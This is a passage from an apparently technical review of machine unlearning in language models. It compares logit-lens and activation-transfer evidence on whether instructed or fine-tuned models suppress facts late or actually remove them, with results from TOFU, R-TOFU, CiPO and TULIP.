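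Using the logit lens, Takashiro and colleagues found "Paris" near the end of the Eiffel Tower prompt whichever word they had marked, while "forgot" appeared only at the last layer. They conclude that the models "pretend to forget". However, the two readings come from different tokens. "Paris" was the top prediction just before the end of the prompt, and "forgot" replaced it at the final token, where the reply begins.

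Their summary measure is also weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. It counts the layers where the right answer is the most probable token, and the fine-tuned models averaged only 0.02 to 0.06 on author questions. Even if these figures are shares of all the layers, they amount to at most two layers out of 32.

A low score can be misleading. Training only the last layer gave a score of zero in most tests, but it leaves all the earlier layers unchanged, so any facts there must still be present and the lens failed to detect them. The researchers instead interpret the zeros as more aggressive forgetting. The models trained this way still said "forgot" on 80% to 100% of the author questions where they should have. Changing the last layer is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, though it made two of the three models much worse at answering the other questions.

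A model given only a system prompt may work differently from the fine-tuned models. Those models learned one fixed reply, and a small change near the output can make a single word more probable. They were also shown the forbidden answer, so they could compare it with their provisional answer. An instruction to forget Stephen King doesn't list "Richard Bachman" or any other answer.

Takashiro and colleagues tested the original models with a prompt alone, and the models scored zero on everything. But only the word "forgot" counted as forgetting, and the prompt never told the models to use it, so an ordinary refusal would have counted as a failure. When the prompt included that word and five examples, Llama-2-7B said "forgot" on 90% of the author questions where it should have, but answered only 25% of the others correctly.

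### Models with only an instruction

Rana's tests on one-word answers are closer to instruction-based forgetting, because Qwen2.5-7B had no special training to obey the ban. The expected word became readable only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. On questions where the model was almost certain to give that word, its probability ended above 90% without the ban. With the ban, the probability peaked three layers from the end and fell to 22% when the model obeyed. When the model disobeyed, the probability ended at 86%.

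Rana also copied hidden states from the run without the ban into the run with it. Copying them after the last layer necessarily restores the original prediction, and it raised the forbidden word's probability by 38 points in the cases where the model had obeyed. Copying them two layers earlier raised the probability by at most 7 points, so the last two layers could still apply most of the ban, presumably by attending to the instruction. Suppression can therefore come very late in a prompted model too, at least when the model has to avoid one word that the prompt spells out.

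This late step seems to depend on recognising the target earlier. In one example task, Gurnee and colleagues found that a Claude model needed its earlier-layer representation of a concept to avoid mentioning the concept, but not to name it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes without mentioning something, such as a white bear in the Arctic. They trained classifiers to detect the banned concept in the model's hidden states. The classifiers gave much higher scores when the prompt banned the concept than when it left the concept out, even if the ban described the thing without naming it. But the main test averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, including the words of the ban. When the researchers used only the prompt's last token, the signal from the ban peaked in the first few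 layers and then faded. The results therefore show mostly that the model had read the ban, and are little evidence of whether it had recalled any facts. The model's descriptions never contained the banned words, though they were very slightly closer in meaning to those words than descriptions written without a ban.

### Does late suppression explain the leaks?

If an instructed model finds the answer and then withholds it because it has recognised the target, it should leak more when the question hides the target. Several earlier results fit this prediction, such as GPT-4's "divination" and GPT-4o's weaker protection of Harry Potter characters whose names were masked. On TOFU, the instruction to forget helped only when the question named the author.

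However, a name missing from the question can still appear inside the model. Takashiro and colleagues asked questions that did not contain the marked word, yet their models usually withheld it, perhaps because they recognised it in their own provisional answer. An unstated middle step can also appear. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" became readable in the middle layers. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps redirected the answer in 70% of trials on 50 two-hop questions.

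A capable model asked about the mastermind behind *The Stand* therefore probably represents King before it answers, early enough for the instruction to affect the answer. This may be less likely with a longer chain. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 came to the top one after the other, and 49 followed only in the final layers. If the target surfaces that late, few layers remain to suppress it. This would fit the results of Shah and colleagues, in which the instructed model leaked more on longer chains. But the NPO model also leaked more on longer chains, and it was given no instruction, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

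Recognising the target isn't enough to make a model withhold it, either. In the TOFU test by Kim, Kim and colleagues, the instructed model leaked on more than half of the direct questions, and Qwen often used the forbidden word in Rana's tests even though the prompt quoted it.

The theory also doesn't predict how little some models leak. Llama 3, when instructed to forget, leaked little on RWKU's altered questions, but many of its refusals were probably indiscriminate, and a model that refuses most questions about celebrities can refuse one about King without recognising him. With Phi-3, the remaining share was lower on altered questions than on direct ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

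Late suppression also acts on words, but knowledge can influence an output that contains no forbidden word. This happened in the forecasts that looked compliant but drew on known outcomes. The knowledge shifted a probability, so there was no forbidden word to suppress.

### Forgotten facts in written reasoning

In a reasoning model, unlearning can remove a fact from the answer and leave it in the reasoning written above. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added written reasoning to TOFU's questions, taught them to an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model and then applied weight-level unlearning. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more forgetting. These are the results with two authors to forget:

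| Training | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" in place of the answer only | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| "I don't know" in place of both | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning that gradually ends in uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent on the answer only | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent on the reasoning only | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Training on the answer alone left the reasoning largely intact. Each score combines three measures, and one very low value is enough to make the whole score low, so 0.08 means that at least one measure showed almost no forgetting in the reasoning.

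Yoon and colleagues also made the models skip their reasoning or cut it to one sentence. Some forgotten answers then came back, including from a model that had seemed to forget completely. The refusal apparently depended on the model first reasoning in its usual way.

In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) found that the model Yoon and colleagues had published for these tests scored zero on school mathematics and no better than guessing on MMLU, even before any unlearning. They trained a sounder version and also ran a test about real people that uses neither invented facts nor reasoning written by GPT-4o. Their method, CiPO, has the model write a false answer and reasoning that leads to it, then trains the model to prefer these to its current replies. It samples new replies in each round, so it can target leaks that appear during training.

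| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Correct answers, facts to forget (%) | Leakage in the reasoning (0–100) | Correct answers, facts to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| "I don't know" in place of the answer only | 5 | 64 | 10 |
| Reasoning that ends in uncertainty | 55 | 53 | 50 |
| CiPO | 32 | 44 | 81 |

The second row would rank first on answers alone, although four-fifths of the original leakage in the reasoning remained. With CiPO, the model kept the other facts but still gave nearly a third of the answers it was meant to forget.

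Neither R-TOFU nor CiPO tested a plain instruction to forget. Written reasoning is also an output, and it may not match what happens in the model's layers. A fact that appears in the reasoning is still available to the model, but reasoning that doesn't mention the fact doesn't prove that it is gone.

### Unlearning where the answer becomes readable

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which a fact is already in place. They used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on all of TOFU's fictitious writers and the other on all but 10. They gave both copies the same question and the same beginning of an answer, moved a hidden state from the first copy into the second, and let the second finish the answer. The second copy predicted all of the answers' tokens correctly with the transferred state, compared with 61% without it, a share that reflects how many tokens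 follow from the question or the preceding words.

The transfer already worked at earlier layers, and the layer at which it began to work varied widely between tokens. This is more useful to know than the perfect score at the last layer, where a transfer is almost bound to succeed. RMU acts at one fixed layer, which will be the wrong one for many facts.

TULIP chooses a layer for each token of the forgotten answer. It uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which the right token stays on top, then trains the model to reduce

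cos²(h, w),

where h is the rescaled hidden state at that layer and w is the stored list for the right token. At zero, the hidden state no longer points towards that token. A second term keeps the hidden states for other facts close to the original.

The table gives TOFU's forget quality for 10 authors (higher is better). LUNAR is a method that steers hidden states towards refusals.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Original questions | Reworded questions | Weights rounded to 4 bits |
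|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

Rewording the questions hardly affected TULIP, but reworded questions still make the same request, so we can't infer from this how TULIP would handle aliases or chains. Rounding the weights did much more harm. It may have brought facts back, as Qian and colleagues found after NPO, or changed the answers in some other way. TULIP also did worse on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, scoring only 0.16 with 20 authors to forget.

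One printed example does hide the target, requiring the model to name a geology author born in Karachi on a certain date. The NPO model answered "HinaAmeen", which is correct except for the missing space, and the RMU model also gave the right name. LUNAR's model answered that the name was not provided. TULIP's model answered "Anaya Jehangir", the same wrong name as the ignorant copy.

### Suppressed or removed?

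Instructions to forget can suppress knowledge but not remove it, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it depends on the method. Suppression describes the models trained to say "I don't know" only in their answers, and the Harry Potter model in which Lynch and colleagues' classifiers could still pick out correct answers. It describes TULIP less well, though a hidden state that no longer points towards "civil engineer" might still carry the fact in a form the logit lens can't read.

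Forgetting may also be a matter of degree. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes models whose weights lie on a straight line between the original model and an unlearned one:

weights at t = (1 − t) · original weights + t · unlearned weights, with t from 0 to 1.

As t rose, the answers usually stopped matching the reference wording well before forget quality improved. The paper calls this "first suppress, then unlearn". The pattern suggests that stopping training early could leave a model that has changed its wording but kept the facts, although points on this line aren't actual stages of training.

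The transfer test from TULIP could help distinguish suppression from removal. Kim, Shen and colleagues took hidden states from a model that was free to answer. Researchers could instead take them from an instructed model that refuses to name the occupation of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, and from an unlearned model that gets it wrong. If a middle-layer state from either model makes the ignorant copy say "civil engineer", that model had found the fact and suppressed it later. A failed transfer would be weaker evidence, because the model might store the fact in its weights without using it for that question. To check, researchers could retrain the unlearned model and the ignorant copy on a few related facts. If only the unlearned model recovers the father's occupation, the fact was never fully removed.
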